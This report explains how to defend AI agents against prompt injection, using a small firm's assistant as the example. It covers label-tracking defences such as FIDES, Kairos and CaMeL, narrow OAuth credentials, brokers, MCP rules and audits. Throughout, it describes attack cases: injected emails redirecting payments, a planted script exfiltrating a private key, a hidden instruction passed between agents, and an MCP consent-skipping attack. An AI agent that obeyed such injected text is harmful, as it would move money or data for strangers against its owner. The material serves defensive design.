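Suppose the owner asks the assistant to check the latest emails and add any requested meeting to the calendar. The reader first checks whether an email contains such a request and returns yes or no. The planner reads only that answer and, if it is yes, has the reader fill in a form with the date, time and guests. The planner then passes the form to the calendar tool without reading it. A stranger can put a false meeting in the owner's calendar, but can't get the assistant to send an email instead.

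FIDES guarantees that data with the wrong labels cannot flow directly into a tool call that the policy protects. This is weaker than noninterference, because someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, might still learn something about private data. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker guarantee because preventing such leaks would mean blocking nearly every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything private.

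The guarantee also requires correct labels. In their tests, the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. A firm would not have a list of attacked fields for its own data. If it labelled customer account notes as trusted, and customers could edit them, an attack through those notes would pass every check.

Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. Those 21 succeeded because the FIDES planner sometimes opened an untrusted variable. With the checks on, the benchmark counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers inspected each one and concluded that none was a real breach. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when not under attack.

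| Application | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The second column of figures shows the effect of letting a single email make the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES recovers part of the loss everywhere except in travel. The travel policies allow many tools to run on untrusted data, so the ordinary agent lost nothing there, while GPT-4o had trouble using FIDES's variables correctly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, so some of the loss comes from the model and should shrink as models improve.

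### Kairos

CaMeL and FIDES replace the part of the agent that plans its actions, which an operator of a closed commercial agent can't do. Kairos, by Hempel and colleagues, leaves the agent as it is and runs it in a small virtual machine. Every change to the owner's files and every network request has to pass through a monitor on the host, which checks it. The check doesn't depend on whether the request came from a tool or from a script the agent wrote.

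For each action, the monitor asks three questions:

- Does one of the operator's rules forbid the action? If so, the monitor refuses it.
- Do the values that steer the action, such as a recipient, an address or a command, match values from a trusted source?
- May the data in the action go to that destination?

If no rule forbids the action and the answers to the other two questions are yes, the monitor lets it through. Otherwise, the monitor holds it. The agent carries on with a temporary copy of its files or a placeholder reply, and a separate decision-maker decides whether to allow the action before it takes permanent effect. The decision-maker can be a person, though the tests used GPT-4.1. If the agent needs the answer to a request at once, such as when it fetches a web page, the request has to wait for the decision.

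Delaying a decision about an action can reveal its purpose. Suppose a coding agent reads an online guide with instructions to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many projects use such scripts, so the monitor holds the installation but lets the agent continue. When the agent later saves its work, the script runs and tries to send the owner's private key to an outside address. The monitor blocks the transfer, and the decision-maker now has a reason to discard the script.

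Hempel and colleagues compared Kairos with CaMeL on AgentDojo. In each cell, the first figure is the share of tasks the agent completed with no attack present, and the second is the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% / 47.0% | 38.0% / 0.2% | 85.1% / 2.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 87.0% / 28.3% | 40.4% / 0.4% | 84.6% / 1.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.8% / 32.3% | 26.5% / 0.0% | 32.3% / 2.4% |

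With Kairos, the agents did about as much work as they did undefended, but a few more attacks succeeded than with CaMeL. In a test where the monitor refused everything it would otherwise have put on hold, the GPT-4.1 agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks. About half of the completed work therefore depends on the decision-maker.

Kairos guarantees that no action takes effect outside the virtual machine before the monitor releases it, provided that the monitor covers every way out and that the host and the model's provider are trustworthy. It does not guarantee that the monitor releases only the right actions. Hempel and colleagues note that the monitor identifies trusted values by comparing text, ignoring only differences in spacing and capitalisation, so it can't distinguish an attacker's value from an identical trusted one or recognise a secret that the agent has encoded. They therefore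 assume that an agent under an attacker's influence doesn't disguise the data it handles.

The decision-maker also has to read some of the stranger's text to judge an action, so the stranger can use that text to try to persuade it. When AutoDojo's attacker rewrote its attacks for Kairos, 8.8% succeeded, mostly in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document and the decision-maker mistook the document's instructions for the user's own. The owner's request to pay an emailed invoice is such a task.

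AgentDojo also tests less than a real installation would face. Its tools exist only inside the benchmark, so the researchers connected Kairos to them through an adapter. The results show how well the labels and the decision-maker work, but no attacker in these tests tried to escape the virtual machine.

### Paying the invoice

The owner writes, "Pay the invoice from Marsh Printing." The firm has a supplier record that lists each supplier's account number, and a list of open orders with the agreed prices. Only the owner can change either of them. The values that might go into the payment then have these labels:

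| Value | Source | Integrity | Role in the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name | Owner's request | Trusted | Selects the supplier record and the order |
| Account number on the invoice | Email | Untrusted | Comparison only |
| Account number on file | Supplier record | Trusted | Receives the money |
| Amount on the invoice | Email | Untrusted | Comparison only |
| Agreed price | Order list | Trusted | Sets the sum to pay |

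The reader extracts the account number and the amount from the email. Both values stay untrusted because a stranger wrote them, no matter how carefully the reader extracts them. Ordinary software then compares them with the firm's records. If both match, the payment tool receives the account number from the supplier record and the price from the order list. The email can affect only the result of the comparison, which is a yes or a no. The policy has to accept that one bit of influence, because otherwise no email could lead to a payment.

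An attacker who controls the email can now either delay the payment by causing a mismatch or get the firm to pay Marsh Printing what it already owes. The software should also mark the order as paid, or a second copy of the invoice would pass the same comparison and the firm would pay twice.

If the account number doesn't match, or the firm has no order on file, a person has to decide. The confirmation screen should show the account number and amount that the payment tool will receive. The software should fill these in without using the model, because a model that has read the email could write whatever the attacker wanted. When the owner confirms, the software changes the two values from untrusted to trusted for this one payment. Security researchers call this step endorsement. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that some AgentDojo tasks depend on it.

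The owner still has to know whether the new account number is genuine. The email is no evidence of that, but the owner can check by calling the supplier on the phone number in the supplier record. Confirmation also works only while the owner reads each request carefully, and people read less carefully as requests become more frequent.

The same labels would stop the fraud in which a stranger's email on Monday changes the account number for Tuesday's payment, as long as the agent's memory keeps the labels. Kairos gives each file the agent writes the combined label of everything the agent has read so far. A note about the supplier's new account number would therefore still be untrusted on Tuesday, and the payment would need a match or a confirmation. If the runtime saved the note without its label, the check could not detect that the number came from an untrusted source.

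### False facts in the right place

Labels control which values an action may use, but they don't ensure that those values are true. If the owner lets the assistant pay any invoice under 100 euros from a known supplier without an order, a dishonest supplier can send an invoice for 99 euros every week. Each payment goes to a permitted account for a permitted sum. A bookkeeper could also pay these invoices by mistake, but might notice the pattern.

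Other tasks depend entirely on untrusted content. If the owner asks for a summary of this week's complaints, one complaint can include an instruction to leave out the others. Costa and colleagues accept that a reader may return an incorrect summary. Their policy prevents the complaint from triggering a tool call, but the owner may still act on a misleading report.

The policy also has to cover every field through which a value can leave. The defence in *The Same Zero* checked a list of fields that name a recipient, such as "recipient", "to" and "account". AgentDojo's email tool used "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the defence didn't check the addresses in those fields. The defence's developers later extended the list. An operator who adds a new tool can easily make the same mistake, because nothing fails visibly until an attacker uses the unchecked field.

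### Plans that depend on what the email says

CaMeL's planner has to write its program before anyone has read the email, so this approach works only when the owner can say in advance what should happen. It can't handle a request such as "Do whatever the accountant's letter asks", because the letter determines the steps. Costa and colleagues found that the right steps depended on the data in 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks, compared with 5% of its office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks.

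FIDES can handle some of these if the planner offers the reader a fixed list of possible steps. For the accountant's letter, the list might be "send a document", "book a meeting" and "ask the owner". A stranger who wrote the letter could choose among those steps but not add to them. This doesn't work when the owner can't list the steps beforehand.

AgentDyn, another benchmark, consists of open-ended tasks in which the agent discovers what to do along the way. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of that comparison because it fixes its program at the start. Kairos did better than the other defences they compared, but under attack its agent completed 37.1% of the tasks, compared with 55.5% for an undefended agent. This gap grew with the number of actions on hold, since later steps often needed the results of earlier ones.

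Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper in which 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations openly accept this limit. Their designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. That may be a good trade-off for the small firm, because the owner can list the steps for paying a supplier, answering a customer or moving a meeting.

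### Labels that spread too far

Combined data takes the more restrictive label, so labels tend to become stricter as an agent works. In one of the Slack tasks, the planner in FIDES asked for a list of all channels, although the request already named the right one. The list contained untrusted text, so the unnecessary call made the conversation untrusted and blocked the rest of the task. Many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow it, but the agent could then no longer schedule a payment or update the user's details. Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended effects of the policy.

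An operator can respond by labelling more sources as trusted or by letting more tools accept untrusted data. Either change lets the agent do more work but removes some protection. If the firm marked all email from known suppliers as trusted, the assistant could pay their invoices without any comparison, but anyone who broke into a supplier's mailbox could then direct the payments. More precise labels are better where possible. In the invoice example, the supplier's name, the price and the account number are each labelled by source, so a value from an untrusted email doesn't make the other values untrusted.

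### When one agent instructs another

Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. To study this, Peters-Gill and colleagues start with three agents that each run CaMeL. A coordinating agent asks a database agent for information about job applicants, summarises it, and tells a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague named Julie on Slack. The researchers put an instruction in the database to email the same information to an outside address.

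The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated the database text as untrusted, and their plans did not change. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its written request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the hidden instruction and added the email to its plan. The applicants' data went to the attacker even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules.

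Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by having the coordinating agent put only trusted text in its request and pass untrusted values separately, in variables that the next planner can't read. On a benchmark they built for groups of agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL on its own, and none with the new method. The 0.2% rate shows that the guarantee for one agent does not extend to several. Agents completed fewer tasks with the new method, though the drop was smaller with stronger models.

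The small firm would face this problem if the owner's agent passed invoices to a separate payments agent. If the owner's agent wrote "Pay this:" and pasted in the email, it would present the stranger's words as the owner's request. It should instead specify which order to pay and leave out the email.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Tracking labels requires changes to the runtime that most operators can't make. In late 2025, Meta proposed a simpler rule for people who design agents, the Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

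- It processes input that an attacker could have written.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should act only under the supervision of a person or some other reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's test for data theft, but it also covers harmful changes such as deleting files.

An assistant that pays emailed invoices has all three properties, so the rule calls for supervision. Comparing invoices with the firm's own records could provide that supervision for those that match an order, and the owner could confirm the rest. A designer can reach this conclusion in a minute from a list of the agent's tools and inputs, without predicting how the model will behave.

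An agent can satisfy the rule and still be dangerous. The firm's support agent reads email from strangers and sends replies but has no access to private files, so it has only two of the properties. A stranger could still get it to send insulting messages to other customers in the firm's name. Whether an agent passes also depends on what its designers count as sensitive. If they don't count a shared calendar, an agent that reads web pages and edits the calendar passes, even though a malicious page could make it cancel every meeting.

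Like Willison's test, the rule can miss text that passes between sessions. Two sessions that share a memory may each seem to have only two properties, unless the designer counts saved notes as input that an attacker could have written. To apply the rule properly, the designer has to know where the contents of the agent's memory came from, which provenance labels record.

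## What would it take to limit what each credential can do?

Compartments and provenance labels reduce the ways a stranger's text can lead to a tool call. If a bad call still gets through, the outside service checks the attached credential to decide whether to allow it, so the damage depends on what that credential allows.

Suppose the small firm's assistant answers customers with a token for the shared mailbox. The token never expires, and it also works for the calendar and files that the firm keeps with the same provider. It is broader than a reply to one customer requires in six ways:

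| Dimension | Shared mailbox token | One reply to one customer | How to narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Read, send and delete | Send | Scopes |
| Resources | All mail, any recipient | One recipient | Detailed authorisation requests |
| Services | Mail, calendar and files | Mail | Audience restriction |
| Duration | Until someone revokes it | Five minutes | An expiry time |
| Holder | Anyone with a copy | The support agent's runtime | Proof of possession |
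| Purpose | Any task | Answering this email | A check against the task, outside the token |

Purpose is the hardest to limit, because a request to send an email looks the same whatever the reason for it. An operator can only narrow the other five until the credential can serve few other purposes, and have software outside the model compare each request with the task.

### Scopes, audiences and detailed requests

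Most of these mechanisms are part of OAuth, a family of standards that lets a program use someone's account at another service without knowing the password. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes these standards as numbered documents called RFCs. The program, called the client, requests an access token from an authorization server. Once the account's owner approves the request, the client receives the token and presents it to the service.

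A scope is a short string, defined by each service, that names a kind of access, such as `channels:read`. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, RFC 9396) explains that scopes work for coarse requests, such as reading someone's profile, but can't express "transfer 45 euros to Merchant A". A scope for sending mail would likewise cover every recipient, unless the mail service defined a separate scope for each.

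Scopes also usually don't specify which services should accept a token. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, RFC 8707) adds a `resource` parameter, which the client sets to the address of the service it wants to use. The authorization server can then name that service in the token as its audience, and any other service should refuse the token. In the standard's example, a user approves access to a calendar and a contacts service together, but the client then requests a token that works only for the calendar.

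A token can name several services as its audiences, but Campbell and colleagues encourage clients to request a separate token for each. If a token names two services, either one can use it to access the other. Each permission also applies at both services, so a client that requests "read" for its files and "send" for its mail in one token gets four combinations of permission and service instead of the two it needs.

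RFC 9396 goes further and replaces the short string with a structured description. A client that wants to make a payment can specify the amount, the currency, the payee and the account number. For the support reply, a request might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "mail_reply",
  "locations": ["https://mail.example.com"],
  "actions": ["send"],
  "recipient": "anna@example.org",
  "in_reply_to": "4812",
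  "max_messages": 1
}
```

`mail_reply` is an invented type, so a mail service would have to define it and enforce each field. The authorization server must reject a request with an unknown type or field, so a misspelt limit causes an error instead of producing a token without that limit.

As with audiences, a single description covers every combination of the values it lists. In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, a client that lists "read" and "write" alongside "contacts" and "photos" may also write to the contacts. A client that only needs to read contacts and write photos has to send two separate descriptions.

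### Expiry and proof of possession

An expiry time limits how long a stolen token is useful. One example token in the token exchange standard lasts only 60 seconds. But a prompt injection takes effect while the agent is working and its token is still valid, so a short lifetime does little against it. Expiry helps mainly with copies of the token left in logs, files or old conversations.

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026), from a company that sells login software, lists browser extensions and careless logging among the ways tokens leak. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes a way to tie a token to its holder. The client creates a pair of cryptographic keys, and the authorization server links the token to the public key. With each request, the client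 sends a small proof signed with the private key. A service that receives the token without a matching proof refuses it.

An agent with a shell may be able to read both the token and the private key, and a thief who gets the agent to copy both can use them. The key therefore has to be kept where the agent's tools can't reach it. Even then, proof of possession doesn't stop an attacker from misleading an agent that rightfully holds the credential, which is the usual problem with agents.

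### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

Hardy wanted a program to act with a ticket supplied by whoever made the request. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a modern version for cloud services, called a macaroon. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued it, but only the issuer can remove them.

The design uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute the code, and the code doesn't reveal the key. The service starts with a secret key *K* and a random identifier. Each caveat then uses the previous code as its key:

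- *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)
- *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "operation is send")
- *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "recipient is anna@example.org")

Each macaroon contains the identifier, its caveats and only the last code in the chain. Someone who holds *s*₁ can compute *s*₂ and pass on the narrower macaroon. Whoever receives it can't recover *s*₁ from *s*₂, so they can't remove the limit on the recipient. When a request arrives with the macaroon, the service recomputes the chain from *K*, checks that the last code matches, and tests the request against every caveat.

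All of a macaroon's caveats must hold at once. If one caveat sets the expiry to 10:05, adding another that sets it to midnight does not extend the deadline.

A caveat can also require proof from a third party. The firm's payment macaroon could require fresh proof from the owner's phone that the owner had approved the payment. The agent could hold the macaroon but not use it without that proof.

Macaroons are still bearer tokens, although caveats can restrict who may use them and where. Only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because verification needs the secret key. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier public-key systems could do as much or more, and that the advantage of macaroons is speed and ease of adoption. Madden (2024), in *Macaroons*, shows that they can carry ordinary OAuth limits on scope, audience and expiry, but gives the lack of a standard as a reason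 not to use them. A firm can use them only with services that accept them, or inside software it controls.

### The subject and the actor

A narrow token should also identify the party for whom an action is taken and the program or person taking it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., RFC 8693) specifies how a program can trade one token for another that identifies both, and calls the first the subject and the second the actor.

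For the reply to Anna, the subject is the firm's support desk. Anna asked for the reply, but she has no rights in the firm's mailbox. The actor is the support agent. The exchange request has these fields:

| Field | Required | Meaning | Value for the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| `grant_type` | Yes | Marks the request as a token exchange | The standard's fixed value |
| `subject_token` | Yes | Identifies the party for whom the agent acts | The support desk's token |
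| `subject_token_type` | Yes | Gives the kind of subject token | Access token |
| `actor_token` | No | Identifies the party that will act | The support agent's token |
| `actor_token_type` | With an actor token | Gives the kind of actor token | Signed identity token |
| `resource` | No | Gives the address of the target service | The mail service's address |
| `audience` | No | Gives the target service's agreed name | Omitted |
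| `scope` | No | Lists the permissions wanted | Send mail |
| `requested_token_type` | No | Gives the kind of token wanted | Access token |

The authorization server checks the tokens and its own policy. If it agrees, it returns the new token with its type and, preferably, its lifetime in seconds. It must also state the scope if that differs from the one the client requested. The new token could contain these fields:

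```
{
  "iss": "https://login.firm.example",
  "aud": "https://mail.example.com",
  "sub": "support-desk",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "exp": 1791367500
}
```

Here `iss` is the issuer, `aud` the audience, `sub` the subject, `act` the actor and `exp` the expiry time. Jones and colleagues call this exchange delegation. Without the `act` field, it would be impersonation, and the mail service could not tell the agent from the support desk. The field is also useful evidence for an audit.

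A subject token can include a `may_act` field, which names a party allowed to act for the subject. The authorization server can use this field to refuse an exchange requested by another agent. The server should also require the client to identify itself, because otherwise anyone who stole a token could trade it for tokens to other services.

Exchanging a token for a narrower one normally leaves the original valid. If the runtime exchanges the support desk's broad token but keeps it on disk, an attacker can still use it. The exchange therefore has to happen outside the agent.

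### The intersection of four sets of rights

The authorization server still needs a rule for deciding how much the new token should allow. An action should go ahead only if the principal, the agent, the channel and the task all permit it:

*R*(effective) = *R*(principal) ∩ *R*(agent) ∩ *R*(channel) ∩ *R*(task).

AgentKernel applies the same principle to the policies of the developer, the operator and the context. The version above also includes the principal, which prevents employees from using an agent to do things they couldn't do themselves. Limiting permissions to the task matters most when the channel is trusted. Requests in the owner's chat may authorize payment of any invoice, but a request to pay Marsh Printing should not allow a payment to anyone else.

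For the reply to Anna, the four sets might be:

| Source of the limit | Actions | Recipients | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal: the support desk | Read, send and delete | Anyone | No limit |
| Agent: the support agent | Read and send | Anyone | No limit |
| Channel: the support inbox | Send | Whoever wrote the email | No limit |
| Task: answer message 4812 | Send one message | Anna | Until 10:05 |
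| Effective rights | Send one message | Anna | Until 10:05 |

The agent doesn't need permission to read the mailbox, because the runtime gives it the text of Anna's message. The runtime should also take Anna's address from the message without using the model. An attacker can forge a sender's address, but that would only make the firm send an answer to someone who hadn't asked for it.

Suppose an instruction in Anna's email takes control of the support agent. Until someone revoked the shared mailbox token, the agent could use it to forward old correspondence to her, delete it, or write to every customer in the firm's name. The narrow token would only let it send one message to Anna.

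If the firm answers 40 emails a day and issues a five-minute token for each, valid tokens exist for at most 200 minutes a day, or about 14% of the time. A thief who obtained one could use it only to write to the customer it named, and not after the agent had replied.

The narrow token puts no limit on what the message says. Anna could still get the agent to promise her a refund.

OAuth does not compute the intersection, and token exchange doesn't require a new token to be narrower than the old one. Lodderstedt and colleagues also warn that there is no standard way to compare two detailed requests, because each service defines its own fields. Permission to write may include permission to read at one service but not at another. Software that compares only the words would find no overlap between "read" and "write", even where the correct intersection is "read". Whoever applies the rule therefore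 has to know how each service interprets its permissions.

### A credential broker, step by step

A credential broker is a service outside the agent that holds the secrets and attaches them to approved requests. It can apply the intersection rule even when the outside service accepts only broad credentials. For the reply to Anna, it could work like this:

1. The email arrives, and the channel adapter registers a task with the broker. The task record contains the channel, the sender, the message number and the deadline.
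2. The broker works out the task's rights and gives the support compartment's runtime a random reference to the record.
3. The model produces a call to send an email. The runtime forwards the call to the broker with the reference but no credential.
4. The broker verifies that the call came from the support compartment, for example by a key that only that compartment's runtime holds, and that the reference belongs to it.
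5. The broker compares the action, the recipient and the time with the task's rights, and refuses the call if any of them falls outside.
6. The broker obtains a short-lived token, or takes out the stored key if the service offers nothing narrower, and sends the email.
7. The broker records its decision and returns the result without the credential.

The fourth step is necessary because another compartment might obtain or guess the reference. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes this attack on references to stored state and recommends that a server tie each reference to the verified user it belongs to.

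Project Navi, a company that responded to a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) consultation on agent identity, proposes a related design for agents that write software. The design puts an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged runner in separate containers, and includes a step in which a person gives informed consent.

A broker keeps the agent from revealing a secret, but does not by itself stop anyone from using the secret through the agent. Suppose the firm's broker attached the payment credential to any correctly formatted payment request from the runtime. The broker would be a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because a stranger's email could still cause a payment even though the model would never see the credential.

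Software outside the model must therefore give the broker the channel and task that each call came from. If the model supplies the channel itself, an attacker's text can lead it to write "owner". The broker also can't detect that the owner's conversation includes text from a malicious web page, unless the runtime passes on provenance labels. It can't check whether a permitted payment is based on a false invoice. The broker holds every secret, so anyone who takes control of it gets all of them.

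### Why MCP servers must not pass tokens through

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language-model applications to outside systems. An MCP server sits between the agent and a service such as a mail provider, and often performs some of a broker's functions.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids the simplest way to build such a server, which is to have it accept the user's mail token from the agent and forward that token to the mail provider. MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (July 2026 revision) requires a server to accept only tokens issued specifically for it. When the server calls another service, it must use a separate token from that service's own authorization server.

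If servers accepted each other's tokens, an attacker who broke into one service could use the tokens found there to access the others. An agent that held a token for the mail provider could also bypass the MCP server and any of its checks or rate limits.

The passthrough ban doesn't limit what the second token can do, so a server can comply and still use one mailbox credential with full access for all its users. In *MCP's Identity Crisis*, peteski22 (2025) complained that the protocol's June 2025 version banned passthrough without providing a standard way to log in to the services behind a server. According to tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), developers had an open request for token exchange support in May 2026, and companies were improvising in the meantime. Both sources are personal blogs, but they agree with the specification on the ban and describe the same gap.

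An MCP server can also become a confused deputy without forwarding any token. The protocol's guidance describes an attack on servers that use one fixed identity at an outside service for all their clients:

1. A user approves the MCP server's access to, say, a file service. The file service stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember the approval.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the MCP server, giving the attacker's own web address for replies, and sends the user a link.
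3. The user clicks the link. The file service recognises the server's identity and the cookie, and skips the consent screen.
4. The MCP server sends a login code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can now reach the user's files through the server.

The user approved the MCP server but never the attacker's client. The file service could not tell the clients apart because they all appeared under the same identity. To prevent the attack, the server must ask the user to approve each new client before contacting the file service.

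Some installations aren't subject to these rules. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification makes authorization optional. It also directs local servers that communicate with the agent through standard input and output to take their credentials from the environment (the settings of the machine or process). If the firm ran all six tools this way, the specification would not require any of their credentials to be narrow.

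The protocol's way of choosing scopes can also produce broad tokens. A general-purpose client usually can't judge which scopes it needs (Model Context Protocol, 2025). If the server doesn't specify any, the client requests every scope the server lists. The guidance recommends that servers avoid listing every possible scope, start with a few low-risk ones, and ask for more when an operation needs them.

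When a client asks for more scopes, the guidance recommends that it combine them with those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose access. An agent that does many kinds of work in one long session could therefore end up with nearly the same broad token that the gradual approach was meant to avoid. A separate token for each task would prevent this.

### When an agent hands work to a sub-agent

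An agent sometimes gives part of a task to another agent, called a sub-agent. The sub-agent should get no right that the first agent lacks, and only those rights that its part of the task needs. If *R*₀ is what the first agent may do and *Tᵢ* is what the *i*th hand-off requires, then after *n* hand-offs

*Rₙ* = *R*₀ ∩ *T*₁ ∩ *T*₂ ∩ … ∩ *Tₙ*.

Each step can remove rights but can't add any. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to pay three approved orders, numbered 71 to 73, for a total of 1,140 euros. The owner's agent gives order 72 to a payments agent, which has another agent read the invoice:

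| Party | May pay | Maximum | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Any invoice | The account's balance | No limit |
| Owner's agent | Orders 71, 72 and 73 | 1,140 euros | 30 minutes |
| Payments agent | Order 72 | 380 euros | 5 minutes |
| Invoice reader | Nothing | None | No token |

The owner's agent could do this alone with a macaroon by adding caveats for the order, the amount and the time. If the payments agent then added the caveat "order is 73", the macaroon would require the order to be both 72 and 73, so no payment would satisfy it.

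With token exchange, the authorization server would issue a new token for the payments agent. The `act` field can contain another `act` field, so the token can identify the payments agent as the current actor and the owner's agent as an earlier one. But Jones and colleagues specify that a service must ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request. If the authorization server gave the payments agent a token for all invoices, the token would allow access to all of them, even if it listed the owner's agent, which has narrower rights, as an earlier actor. The authorization server therefore has to limit the token's rights when it issues the token.

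The two tokens also have separate lifetimes. If the owner cancelled the task and revoked the first agent's token, the payments agent's token would keep working until it expired, unless the authorization server could revoke both together. A five-minute limit keeps this period short.

Spending limits need more care than lists of permitted actions. A caveat such as "at most 1,140 euros" applies to each request on its own. If the owner's agent copied that limit into tokens for three payments agents, they could each spend the full amount, or 3,420 euros in total. To prevent this, either the owner's agent has to divide the budget among them, or the payment service has to track total spending across all tokens derived from the original.

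### Keys that are hard to narrow

Some services offer only one key, which allows everything the account can do. A broker can refuse most requests before it uses such a key, but anyone who gets a copy of the key can bypass the broker's limits. The firm could reduce the damage by using a separate account for each compartment. A support account with its own mailbox would contain no supplier contracts, and a payment account with a small balance would cap the loss from fraud.

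Refresh tokens are a less visible problem. A client uses a refresh token to get new access tokens without asking the user again, so the refresh token usually lasts much longer than an access token. Under RFC 8707, it also remains tied to everything the user originally approved. In the calendar example, the client received an access token for the calendar only, then used the refresh token to get one for the contacts.

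If the runtime stores a refresh token next to a five-minute access token, a thief who copies both has access to the calendar and contacts for as long as the refresh token works, so the refresh token should stay in the broker. MCP requires authorization servers to replace refresh tokens regularly for clients that can't keep a secret, and proof of possession can also tie refresh tokens to a key.

Separate tokens don't help if they have the same permissions, as Cline found when its nightly tokens could also publish production releases. An operator has to check what the service allows each token to do, whatever the token's name or intended use.

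To make a detailed authorization request, a client has to know which request types a service accepts and which fields each type contains. RFC 9396 lets an authorization server list the types it supports, but has no standard way to describe their fields. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a standard format in which services could publish those descriptions. Until services adopt such a format, developers have to learn each service's fields separately, which is hard to do for a general-purpose agent that connects to new services.

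### Which standards exist, and which are still drafts

The four RFCs on token exchange, audience restriction, detailed requests and proof of possession are Proposed Standards. The IETF has reviewed and approved them, so developers can build on them now. Internet drafts don't have that status. Anyone can submit one, and it expires after six months unless it is renewed or becomes an RFC.

| Work | Status | Bearing on agents |
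|---|---|---|
| RFC 8693, token exchange | Proposed Standard | Identifies subject and actor |
| RFC 8707, resource indicators | Proposed Standard | Limits a token to a service |
| RFC 9396, detailed requests | Proposed Standard | Describes one payment or one file |
| RFC 9449, proof of possession | Proposed Standard | Ties a token to a key |
| OAuth 2.1 | IETF working group draft | MCP's authorization rules build on it |
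| OAuth Actor Profile | Individual draft, April 2026 | Would make tokens describe agents consistently |
| OAuth actor chains | Individual draft, June 2026 | Would make chains of agents verifiable |
| NIST paper on agent identity | Draft concept paper, February 2026 | Asks what guidance agents need |

McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards supply useful parts but no consistent way to represent an agent that acts for a user across several kinds of token, and proposes one. A later version of the proposal, *OAuth Actor Profile*, explicitly leaves each organisation to decide whether a given agent may act for a given person, so the firm would still have to write its own table of permissions even if the IETF adopted it.

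*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) deals with hand-offs. RFC 8693 lets a token list earlier actors but sets no common rules for how successive servers should preserve, extend and check that list. The draft proposes six ways to do so, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose. Employees of Oracle, JPMorgan Chase, Telefónica and Aryaka wrote it, so large companies evidently want such a standard, but the IETF has not necessarily agreed to it.

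NIST is at an earlier stage. On 5 February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, NCCoE asks, among other things, whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the paper as the outline of a proposed project.

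The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of a talk planned for 10 November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The NCCoE has released a summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

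## What can an audit establish when agents share credentials?

At 14:02 on a Tuesday, the small firm's bank sends 380 euros to an account that nobody at the firm recognises. The bank received a valid credential and a correctly formatted request, so it had no reason to refuse. To find out what happened, an auditor has to answer four questions:

1. Which agent made the payment?
2. For which principal did it act?
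3. What permission allowed it?
4. Which input led to it?

Attributing an action requires evidence of which agent acted, on whose behalf, whether the action was allowed, and what the model had read. A credential that only one agent can use identifies the agent. To show on whose behalf the agent acted, the credential must also identify the person or organisation behind the request, as a token with a subject and an actor does. An audit has to check a payment against both the bank's rules and the firm's, because a payment that the bank allows can still break the firm's own rules. Evidence of what the model read depends on the firm's records, since the bank never receives that text.

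### What a shared account leaves in the log

Suppose the firm runs separate agents for the owner, the team and the support inbox, but all three can use one payment key. The bank's log might contain this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:11 |
| Customer | The firm |
| Credential | The firm's payment key |
| Action | Transfer of 380 euros |
| Payee | Account ending 4417 |
| Result | Accepted |

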